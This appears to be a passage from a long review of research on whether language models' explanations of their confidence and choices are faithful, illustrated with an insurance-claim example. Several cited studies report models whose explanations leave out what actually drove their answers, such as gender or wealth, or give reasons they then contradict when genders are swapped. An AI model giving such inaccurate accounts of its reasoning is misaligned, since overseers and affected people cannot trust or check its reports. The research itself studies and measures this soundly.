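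Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety, two levels worse on durability and equal on adherence. The contributions are

1.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 + 1.8 − 1.2 + 0 = 1.8

The regression predicts drug A with a probability of 86%. The fitted driver is safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight, so a reply of "A. Efficacy." from the model counts as a mismatch.

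Across all eight settings and three themes, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute that the model named matched the fitted driver in 61.0% of cases. When the researchers instead had the model score how decisive each attribute was, in a new conversation, the top-scoring attribute matched about as often, in 61.3% of cases.

The 61% match rate compares with a maximum of about 80%, because when the regression predicts drug B and the model chose drug A, a model that names a point in favor of A can't match a driver that favors B. A model could also guess by naming any attribute on which its chosen option is better, whether or not that attribute affected the choice. Often only one or two of the four attributes qualify, so this kind of guessing would match roughly half the time if the levels were drawn at random. The models did better than that, but by less than a comparison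 with one in four would suggest.

Some mismatches also occur when two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. The named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11% of the time in the quarter with the largest gaps, though the largest-gap quarter probably includes many cases where only one attribute favored the choice.

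Results varied widely between models around this average. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the fitted driver in 85% of policy choices, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning did so in 37% of software choices. Reasoning improved the match in every theme for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen. Ministral matched less often with reasoning, but that comparison involved two separately trained versions of the model.

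### Control attributes and occlusion tests

The regression could have picked up an accident of the test instead of a real influence. To check, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the drug's packaging or the thickness of its label's border. The models named this attribute as most important in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the regression gave it the largest weight in only 1.1% to 1.6%. So the choices depended on what the attributes meant, and the reports were at least sensible.

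A model's report can be sensible and still be wrong about what caused its choice, so the researchers tested for causes with occlusion. They removed one attribute from the description of both drugs, or set it to "medium" for both, and asked again. With GPT-5-mini, hiding an attribute with a larger fitted weight changed more choices.

The most informative cases are the 314, from three settings, in which the model named one attribute as most important and the regression identified another, the fitted driver. Removing the fitted driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Setting each attribute to "medium" instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively. So the regression is the better guide to what mattered most when the two disagree.

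Some of those changes would have happened anyway. Across the whole experiment, two replies to the same problem differed in their choice about 27% of the time. Some of these pairs had the options or attributes in a different order, and others were repeat samples of the same prompt. The 36.0% for the named attribute isn't far above 27%, although the two figures come from different sets of cases.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

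Plunkett and colleagues present their result as a success, while Freedman and Toni stress how limited the models' reports are. Their conclusions differ mostly because they measured different things.

A correlation over hundreds of attributes can be high if the model gets the general pattern right, but naming the top factor is either right or wrong. If the top two attributes contribute 1.8 and 1.7 and the model reverses them, the correlation hardly changes, but the model names the wrong attribute. Freedman and Toni also asked about a single case, where the answer depends on the options as well as the weights. Even a model that knew its weights perfectly would still have to multiply to work out how much each attribute contributed.

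Whether the weights were instilled or native seems to matter less than whether the model was trained to report them. Before that training, the correlation between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights was 0.54 for instilled weights and 0.46 for native ones. Freedman and Toni studied only native weights, in models that had not been trained to report them.

The two studies also had no models in common, so comparing GPT-4o, from 2024, with the newer GPT-5-mini can't show whether newer models report their weights better. In Freedman and Toni's study, GPT-5-mini matched the fitted driver more often than the smaller GPT-5-nano in all six comparisons. Larger models may therefore do better than the 61% average, but neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

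An insurer could reasonably treat a model's reported weights as a first guess, but they are wrong often enough that the insurer should fit the weights itself before relying on them.

### Fitted weights in hiring and in judging text

Companies can use fitted weights without asking the model to report its own. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 2.0 Flash as a recruiter on a European freelance marketplace. They built 10,800 software developer profiles from every combination of skills, experience, reputation, daily rate and other attributes, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. The model gave a probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale, where 2.5 means 25%.

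A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in these scores. Having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, or 22.5 percentage points. Having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, and having the wrong technical skills by 0.7. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man had almost no effect on average, although some of the other weights shifted slightly with the name.

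A list of reported weights can be too simple, as one result shows. Asking for either less or more than the client's budget lowered a candidate's score. The model's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. A single weight for "daily rate", positive or negative, can't express this. The insurer's model might similarly treat repair bills of both £90 and £9,000 for a new fork as suspicious.

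In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge which of two texts was better overall, and also compare the texts on 87 attributes, one at a time. They then fitted weights that predicted each model's overall verdicts from its own attribute comparisons. They did this to separate two causes of odd verdicts, which are misjudging a quality, such as clarity, and giving that quality an odd weight.

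Each model's fitted weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data. The weights differed much more between models, with an average correlation of 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. An insurer that switches to another model therefore has to fit the weights again.

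Telling a model what to consider doesn't determine how much weight it gives each factor either. Cao and colleagues gave four models a rubric of six criteria, chosen because they best predicted a set of reference verdicts. All four models then agreed with the reference verdicts more often. The fitted weights of three models also moved closer to the weights that would best reproduce those verdicts, but Qwen3.5-4B's moved slightly away. If an insurer tells the model in its prompt that the invoice matters most, the model may repeat this when asked, even though its verdicts may still depend mainly on something else.

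### From choices to confidence

All these studies fitted weights to choices or scores. The hiring study comes closest to stated confidence because the model wrote a probability, but it was the probability that a client would hire someone, not that the model's own answer was right. The model also wasn't asked to report its weights. None of these studies compared a model's reported weights with weights fitted to its stated confidence, so the insurer can't use the correlations of about 0.5 or the 61% to judge how accurate an explanation of the 80% would be.

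The same method works on a model's stated probabilities, and it may need fewer files. A verdict is only a yes or a no, so the insurer needed 100 verdicts to estimate each probability in the first table. If a model instead gave 20%, 50%, 80% and 94% as the probabilities that the four kinds of claim are valid, the same weights could be calculated from those four replies, apart from noise.

The insurer should analyze the probability that the claim is valid, rather than the model's stated confidence in its answer. Suppose the model writes "Yes, 80%" for the cyclist's file and "No, 80%" when the invoice is a crude forgery. The stated confidence is 80% both times, so a regression on it would give the invoice a weight of zero. But "No, 80%" means a 20% probability that the claim is valid. The log-odds therefore go from −1.39 with the forgery to 1.39 with the original invoice, which gives the invoice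 a weight of 2.8.

That weight may reflect more than the evidence. In the earlier example, the evidence contributed 0.6 to the log-odds and the model's commitment to its verdict added 0.8. If the forgery reverses both, the total goes from 1.4 to −1.4. The fitted weight is again 2.8, but the evidence accounts for only 1.2 of it. A model that accurately reported how it had judged the invoice would therefore seem to understate the invoice's importance. The insurer could reduce this problem by asking for the probability that the claim is valid without asking for a verdict first.

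Weights fitted to a model's verdicts can't safely stand in for weights fitted to its confidence, because the two can depend on different things. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their decisions about whether to answer or delegate questions in a game. For most models, stated confidence was more closely related to surface signs of difficulty, while decisions were usually more closely related to how widely the model's token probabilities were spread over the possible answers. If the insurer's model behaves similarly, a long and complicated file could lower its stated confidence without changing its verdict, and only a regression on stated confidence would detect that.

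## Do explanations of confidence name what actually changes it?

Fitted weights describe a model's behavior over hundreds of files. To check the explanation of a single probability, an insurer can change one factor in the file, ask for the probability again in a new conversation, and see whether it changes and whether the explanation had named that factor.

Suppose the model gives the cyclist's claim an 80% probability of being valid, and its explanation mentions only the invoice and the reporting date. The insurer makes four edits, one at a time:

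| Edit | New probability | Change in points | Factor in the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude forgery in place of the invoice | 20% | −60 | yes |
| Report on the same day instead of nine days later | 81% | +1 | yes |
| Cyclist works in a bar instead of a hospital | 68% | −12 | no |
| Bicycle is blue instead of red | 80% | 0 | no |

The explanation is right about the invoice and the color. But it includes the reporting date, which hardly changed the stated confidence, and leaves out the cyclist's job, which did change it.

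A change of a few points may be noise, since Meyer and colleagues saw shifts of that size from rewording alone. The insurer should therefore ask about each version several times and compare the averages.

### Dividing a change between two factors

Single edits can mislead when factors work together. Suppose the insurer blanks out the invoice, the photographs, or both:

| Evidence in the file | Probability that the claim is valid |
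|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Invoice only | 70% |
| Photographs only | 55% |
| Both | 80% |

The invoice adds 20 points to an empty file but 25 to a file that already has the photographs. The photographs add 5 points alone and 10 after the invoice. A Shapley value is the average of a factor's effects over every order in which the factors could arrive:

Invoice: (20 + 25) / 2 = 22.5

Photographs: (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5

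Together they make 30 points, the rise from 50% to 80%, but that is no evidence that the values are right. As *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) notes, Shapley values always add up to the total they divide. Here, both orders of adding the evidence start at 50% and end at 80%, so the two steps in each order must add up to 30, and so must their averages. Even if the model had given implausible answers, such as 10% with only the invoice and 99% with only the photographs, the values would be −29.5 and 59.5, which still add up to 30.

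The insurer can still use the values to check the model's own explanation. If the model reports that the invoice added 10 points and the photographs 20, its total is correct but it ranks the two factors in the wrong order.

Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing factor. Replacing it with a blank page would give different results from replacing it with an invoice from an unknown shop. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a version that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. This version compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The factors that contribute most become the reasons the bank gives the applicant.

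The calculation also works on a number that a model writes. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies it to a risk score from 0 to 10 that a language model gives after reading a company's list of risks. Each heading in the list counts as one factor, and the values are averaged over 30 runs to reduce noise. The number of versions of the file needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added factor, reaching 1,024 for ten factors.

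### CLUE

Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model's uncertainty mention the words that affect it. Their method, CLUE, produces the explanations in four steps:

1. The model reads a claim and two passages of evidence. A program takes the token probabilities of three verdicts (supports, refutes, neutral) and computes their entropy, −Σ p ln p. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, and 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.64. The maximum is 1.10, when all three are equal.
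2. The program uses the model's attention to find pairs of phrases in different texts that are closely connected, such as a dose in the claim and a dose in one of the passages.
3. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The model receives the three most important pairs, gives its verdict, and explains how the pairs affect its confidence. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention toward these phrases while it writes.

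For comparison, the researchers used a plain prompt that asked the model to find the three most influential pairs itself.

They then measured faithfulness with a test called Entropy-CCT. A program inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and records how much the entropy changes in either direction. It also checks whether the new explanation contains the inserted word. With 12 insertions for each of 600 claims, this gives 7,200 results per model and dataset. The score is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the explanation mentions the word. It is positive if explanations tend to mention the words that changed the entropy most.

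| Model | Dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | health claims | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B | health claims | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B | health claims | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | general claims | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B | general claims | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | general claims | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

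The plain prompt scored below zero in all six settings, so its explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words. CLUE reversed this, but even its best score is very small. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. By Sun and colleagues' rule of thumb, explanations with that correlation might mention 55% of the influential words and 45% of the rest.

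With steering, four of the six scores were statistically significant. The significance test treated all 7,200 results as independent, although each claim supplied 12 of them, so it probably overstated their significance.

Plain prompting sometimes scored above zero. On health claims with three passages instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 with the plain prompt and 0.13 with steering. With two passages, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 0.12 with the plain prompt and 0.18 with steering. Its plain explanations scored higher than any guided explanation in the main test.

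The score also ignores whether the explanation gets the direction of the effect right, and a good summary might leave out a random adjective even if the adjective had some effect. But Sun and colleagues also found that when they gave the models three pairs of phrases to discuss, the explanations covered at most 44% of them on average in the main test.

The main limitation for the insurer is that CLUE explains entropy, which a program computes from the model's output layer, rather than the confidence the model wrote. A model could have an entropy of 0.64 and still write "95%". Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence. An explanation could therefore follow the entropy closely and still give the insurer little information about the stated 80%. CLUE also needs access to the model's internal values, so the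 insurer could use it only with an open model.

### How people rated CLUE's explanations

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank explanations of Qwen's uncertainty on 40 claims. For each claim, participants saw one explanation from the plain prompt and one from each version of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and the plain prompt's explanation first 28% of the time.

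The 73% seems to combine both versions of CLUE. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would have put one of them first about 67% of the time. The figure for overall quality was 68%, almost the same as chance. The average ranks on that measure were also close, at 1.97 for the plain prompt and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE.

The participants mostly disagreed with each other. Of the 20 agreement scores, 18 were below 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations. They also don't measure whether the explanations help anyone catch a wrong verdict. Testing that would require a separate experiment with reviewers.

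### Influences that explanations leave out

Random adjectives rarely matter to a decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead changed whole concepts, such as a person's age or a patient's symptoms. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, but none of the explanations mentioned gender.

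In the main experiments, a second language model listed the concepts in each question and wrote versions with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered every version 50 times. The researchers measured a concept's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change, which is zero if the answers stay the same. For the nursing example it would be

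0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

They then correlated these effects with how often the explanations presented each concept as an influence. The table gives the average correlations, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
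| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each column is based on 30 questions, so the intervals are too wide to rank the models. The correlations are much higher than CLUE's, but part of the agreement on the bias questions comes from details such as time and place, which neither affected the answers nor appeared in the explanations.

The omissions are clearer in individual questions. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked how to manage her condition long term. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

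Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two men volunteering at a bake sale, one rich and one poor, was incompetent. The model almost always declined to say and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity was a sensible reason for caution, but the explanation left out the men's wealth, which had triggered it. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity.

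All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers measured changes in answers, not in stated confidence.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

The best evidence for models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover.

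In each test, a model decides a case and explains its decision. Another model, the predictor, sees the case and the decision, and guesses what the first model will decide in a similar case. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

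If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they provide 10 of the 30 percentage points needed to reach 100%, or 33%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

In one example about staff turnover, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about a second case, in which the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors guessed a model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

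Usually the source of the explanation mattered much less. An explanation from a different model that had made the same decision provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the model family. So most of the benefit came from information an outsider could supply, as observers did when they guessed other people's weights in the study by Morris and colleagues. The small remainder was consistent across all five model families, which suggests the models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

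Mayne and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and split the results by this rating:

| Stated confidence | Predictor right without explanation | Predictor right with explanation | Gain in points | Model's own answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 79% | 12 | 57% |
| Medium | 69% | 79% | 10 | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 64% | 5 | 68% |

Explanations helped at every confidence level, but least when confidence was low, which is when a reviewer would most want to know the reasons. High-confidence answers were no more accurate than the others (last column), so stated confidence was a better guide to how useful the explanation was than to whether the answer was correct.

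The low-confidence row is the least certain, because it covers only 2% of the predictions and some models almost never chose "low". The difference between high and medium is more reliable for commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 17 points at high confidence and 9 at medium, and every other commercial model also gained more at high than at medium. The smaller open models had no consistent pattern.

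Some explanations were seriously misleading. In 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the small Qwen3-0.6B, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

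These results are compatible with those of Matton and colleagues. If an insurer's model depends mostly on the invoice and slightly on the cyclist's job, people can use an explanation that names only the invoice to predict most of the model's decisions. But a cyclist couldn't learn from it whether her job counted against her.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

The same explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another because the measures test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues give proofs for several measures, including two common ones. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the factors in the explanation are removed, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those factors remain, and a smaller drop is better.

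Suppose the cyclist's file contains the invoice, the photographs and an email from the repair shop confirming the price. The model gives 80% with all three. One explanation names only the invoice and another names only the photographs:

| Factor named | Probability without it | Drop | Probability with only this factor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 78% | 2 | 70% | 10 |
| Photographs | 72% | 8 | 55% | 25 |

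Removing the invoice barely changes the model's confidence, because the email supports the same price. The explanation that cites the photographs therefore scores better on comprehensiveness (8 against 2). But the invoice alone brings the model closer to 80% confidence than the photographs alone do, so the explanation that cites the invoice scores better on sufficiency (10 against 25, where lower is better).

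Neither measure is wrong, since "the 80% depends on the photographs" and "the invoice is nearly enough for 80%" are both true. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness doesn't determine which kind of claim an explanation should make, and that the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. A reviewer who wants to know which document would change the number if it were missing needs the comprehensiveness measure.

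The choice of edits matters too. Mayne and colleagues object that random words are often irrelevant and that changing one concept at a time misses combinations. Changing one concept can also create impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to medical data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's reaction to such a case may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. To avoid this, Mayne and colleagues compare real cases that differ in one or two features, but the comparison can't always show which feature changed the decision.

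Whether uncertain answers appear to have less faithful explanations can depend on the measure used. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scored the written reasoning that models produce before answering. One measure tracked how much the final answer depended on steps that don't logically support it. This dependence rose with the entropy of the answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Another measure, which covered the whole chain of reasoning, showed no clear relationship with entropy.

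*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests which measures work by creating cases where the right explanation is known. For example, one copy of a model was given the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a lawyer" is an unfaithful explanation for the first copy, so a good measure should score it lower than "she is a researcher".

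Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures, and none was reliably better than a coin toss on every task and model. The best one beat chance in five of eight comparisons. Two measures, including a simple version of the prediction test, almost never picked the right explanation. Their scores are so coarse that the two explanations usually tied, and Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. The benchmark also accounts for some of the poor results, because in one of the four tasks the models often didn't adopt the false information. Still, a single faithfulness score is weak evidence of whether a particular explanation is faithful.

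### Tests of the stated number itself

Several studies have changed a prompt and tracked a model's stated confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ by one clue. A stamp is in one of three cases, and the prompt rules out either two of them or only one. The model then rates, from 1 to 5, how confident it is about whether the stamp is in the yellow case. The answer is certain when two cases are ruled out but a 50/50 guess when only one is, so the rating should be lower when the prompt rules out only one.

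Other studies found that stated confidence changes with things unrelated to the evidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship with the model's internal probabilities. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated identical pieces of reasoning higher on average when given additional context. Kim and Kang cite a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) that a chat model gives an answer lower confidence when the prompt presents it as the user's instead of the model's.

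None of these studies checked whether the model's explanation named what had changed its stated confidence. Sun et al. checked explanations against entropy, while Matton et al. and Mayne et al. checked them against answers. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have edited the input, measured the change in stated confidence, and compared that change with the model's explanation of its confidence.

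An insurer could run this test on its own files, and should edit the prompt as well as the evidence. Suppose the model states 80% confidence with the usual prompt and 88% after someone adds "You are an expert and should answer confidently". If the explanation lists only the invoice and the photographs both times, it omits the added sentence that raised the number.

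## Do ratings of several factors predict errors better than one number?

An insurer that only wants to catch wrong verdicts can ask the model for several ratings of its own work, without needing to know what produced the 80%. It can then check on past claims whether these ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this idea on 12 models and 38 tasks.

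### Seven ratings

The ratings come from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate situations. Besides confidence, three concern competence (effort, understanding and ability) and three are affective (pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance). The prompt doesn't define these terms. The researchers ask only whether the ratings predict errors, and they take no position on whether a model has anything like effort to report.

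The standard tasks include finding a checkmate in one move and unscrambling words. The hard tasks come from more recent benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers calculated AUROC for each rating, reversing the effort rating because high effort should go with errors.

On the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 points for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. The best rating was usually effort or ability, while the affective ratings predicted little.

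Confidence did poorly partly because it varied little. Across all models, 37% of confidence ratings were 10, the maximum, while only 6% of effort ratings were 1, the equivalent end of the effort scale. On the hard tasks, average resolution was 0.046 for effort and 0.020 for confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

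The researchers also measured how much each rating adds to confidence, using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − L / L₀

Here L is the log-likelihood of a formula that predicts errors from the ratings, and L₀ is the log-likelihood of a constant prediction. Suppose L₀ is −600, and L is −540 with confidence alone and −480 with effort added. Effort then adds 0.10 to the pseudo-R², raising it from 0.10 to 0.20. In the study, effort added up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones, with the largest gains in open models. For commercial models, each rating added less than 0.05 on standard tasks, but ability added 0.115 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hard tasks.

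### Which rating suits which task

Three other language models sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. The table gives AUROC for some of these types, with the answers of all 12 models pooled:

| Type of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.723 (effort) |
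| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |
| Average of 17 overlapping types | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

Effort worked best on most tasks that require reasoning. It predicted errors poorly on factual questions, probably because a model recalls wrong facts as easily as right ones. Checking a claim against a policy and an invoice is mostly reasoning, so an insurer would probably try effort first.

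### Choosing the best rating afterward

The gains of 7 to 10 points compare confidence with whichever rating did best on the same answers. Confidence is one of the seven candidates, so the gain can never be negative. Even if all seven were equally good, one would probably score higher than confidence by chance. With independent random errors of 1 point in each AUROC, the best of seven would exceed the true value by about 1.35 points on average.

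Each model answered roughly 3,000 questions at each level of difficulty, so an error of about 1 point is realistic, and chance explains only a small part of the gains. But in a group of 400 answers, the error would be about 2.6 points and the inflation about 3.5 points.

The bigger problem is that a user has to choose a rating before knowing which one will predict errors best. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't choose the rating on one set of answers and test it on another, but the last row of their comparison by task type gives some idea of how much the choice matters. Always using effort beats confidence by 1.8 points, while using the best rating for each task type beats it by 4.6 points. More than half the gain therefore depends on picking the right rating for the task.

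The result also depends on the model. For GPT-5.2 mini, even the best rating for each type gained less than 1 point on average, and effort alone did 2 to 5 points worse than confidence. For Qwen 3 30B Instruct, effort alone did 9 to 15 points better than confidence. An insurer can't assume that effort ratings will help with its own model, so it should test them on past claims first.

### Effort as a measure of difficulty

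A high effort rating could just mean that the question is hard. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the 12 models, rate how difficult each question would be for a language model. They gave it the question but not the answer.

Adding effort to a formula for predicting errors improved it only slightly once the formula included this difficulty rating. On standard tasks, effort raised the pseudo-R² by 0.008, compared with 0.088 when the formula controlled only for the length of the prompt and response. Confidence raised it by 0.010. The results for hard tasks were similar. Effort's contribution was still statistically significant in most models, but it was no longer larger than confidence's.

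Bhattacharyya and colleagues point to some evidence that effort ratings depend on more than the question. Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings depended on the model's own ability. Even so, the ratings may do little more than identify complicated files.

### Plain and learned combinations

Using all seven ratings together should give a better prediction than any one of them, but the result depends on how they are combined. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, compared with confidence alone:

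| Models | Tasks | Plain average | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 commercial | standard | −12.1 | +3.3 | +5.3 |
| 3 commercial | hard | −11.0 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| 9 open | standard | −6.8 | +9.2 | +10.7 |
| 9 open | hard | −10.0 | +14.7 | +16.9 |

Plain averaging gives pleasantness the same weight as effort. Suppose a right verdict gets 9 for confidence, 8 for ease (effort reversed) and 3 for pleasantness, and a wrong one gets 8, 4 and 9. Confidence alone ranks the right verdict higher, but the averages are 6.7 and 7.0, so averaging ranks the wrong one higher. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 give scores of 8.4 and 5.6, which restores the correct order.

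The learned methods find such weights, or more complicated rules, from answers already marked right or wrong. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts answers by questions such as "is effort above 6?". Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained both on four-fifths of the answers and tested them on the rest, so these gains don't come from picking the best-scoring option after seeing the results.

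These results may still be too optimistic for a new kind of task. If questions from the same task appear in both training and test data, the trees can learn to recognize the task from its pattern of ratings and predict that task's usual error rate. The trees are also more flexible than the logistic regression used as the confidence-only baseline. When logistic regression combined all seven ratings within each task type, AUROC was only 0.4 to 5.9 points higher than with the best single rating.

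Averaging can work when every rating is relevant. In another experiment, six models rated their confidence, ability and expected effort before answering hard questions. In five of the six, ranking questions by the unweighted average of the three ratings predicted errors better than ranking by confidence alone. An insurer with too few past claims to learn how much weight to give each rating could therefore average a few competence ratings and leave out pleasantness and self-esteem.

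### Hedging and checking in the reasoning

Some signals don't require the model to rate itself. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count phrases in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", express doubt. Checks, such as "let me verify", are attempts to resolve it. If the reasoning contains h hedges and v checks, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

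HVR = h / (v + 1)

A program compiles a list of phrases for each model from 90 samples of its reasoning, without knowing which answers were right. The SELFDOUBT score then adds the ratio and the stated confidence V after putting them on a common scale:

score = z(−HVR) + z(V)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Suppose the reasoning about the cyclist's claim has six hedges and two checks, so the ratio is 2. If the model's average ratio is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first term is −2. If its average confidence is 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a confidence of 80% makes the second term −0.5. The two terms add up to a score of −2.5, so the claim should go to a reviewer even though 80% is close to the model's usual confidence.

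Across seven models and three multiple-choice tests, the average AUROC was 0.745 for stated confidence, 0.751 for the ratio alone, and 0.790 for the SELFDOUBT score. SELFDOUBT scored 4.4 points higher than stated confidence on average, and scored higher in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and test. Another score, which combined stated confidence with the length of the reasoning, reached 0.775, and its difference from SELFDOUBT wasn't statistically significant.

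When the reasoning contained no hedges, 96.1% of answers were right. A quarter of all answers had such reasoning, but the share ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows users only a compressed summary of its reasoning. Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 apparent errors in this group and concluded that only eight were real, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But they didn't recheck the answers marked right, so their recheck could not have lowered the accuracy.

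The ratio also depends on writing style. An insurer that told its model to write in a confident tone could remove the hedges without removing the errors, and Pandey and colleagues haven't tested how well the method works after such changes.

### The shape of sampled reasoning

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, look at where the reasoning is heading instead of its wording. In the basic version, the model reasons about a multiple-choice question four times without seeing the options. A program then calculates a confidence:

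1. It cuts each piece of reasoning into overlapping windows of 30 words and converts each window into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It does the same for each answer option.
3. It measures the distance from the second-to-last window to each option, as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and averages over the four samples. Call the average distance to option j Dⱼ.
4. It picks the closest option and gives it the probability exp(βDⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(βD) over all the options.

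The researchers fit β to questions with known answers, and the fitted value is negative, so closer options get higher probabilities. With β = −25 and distances of 0.30, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, the closest option gets about 87%. They avoid the last window because it often restates the chosen answer. On one of the tests, wrong options tended to be closer than right ones in that window.

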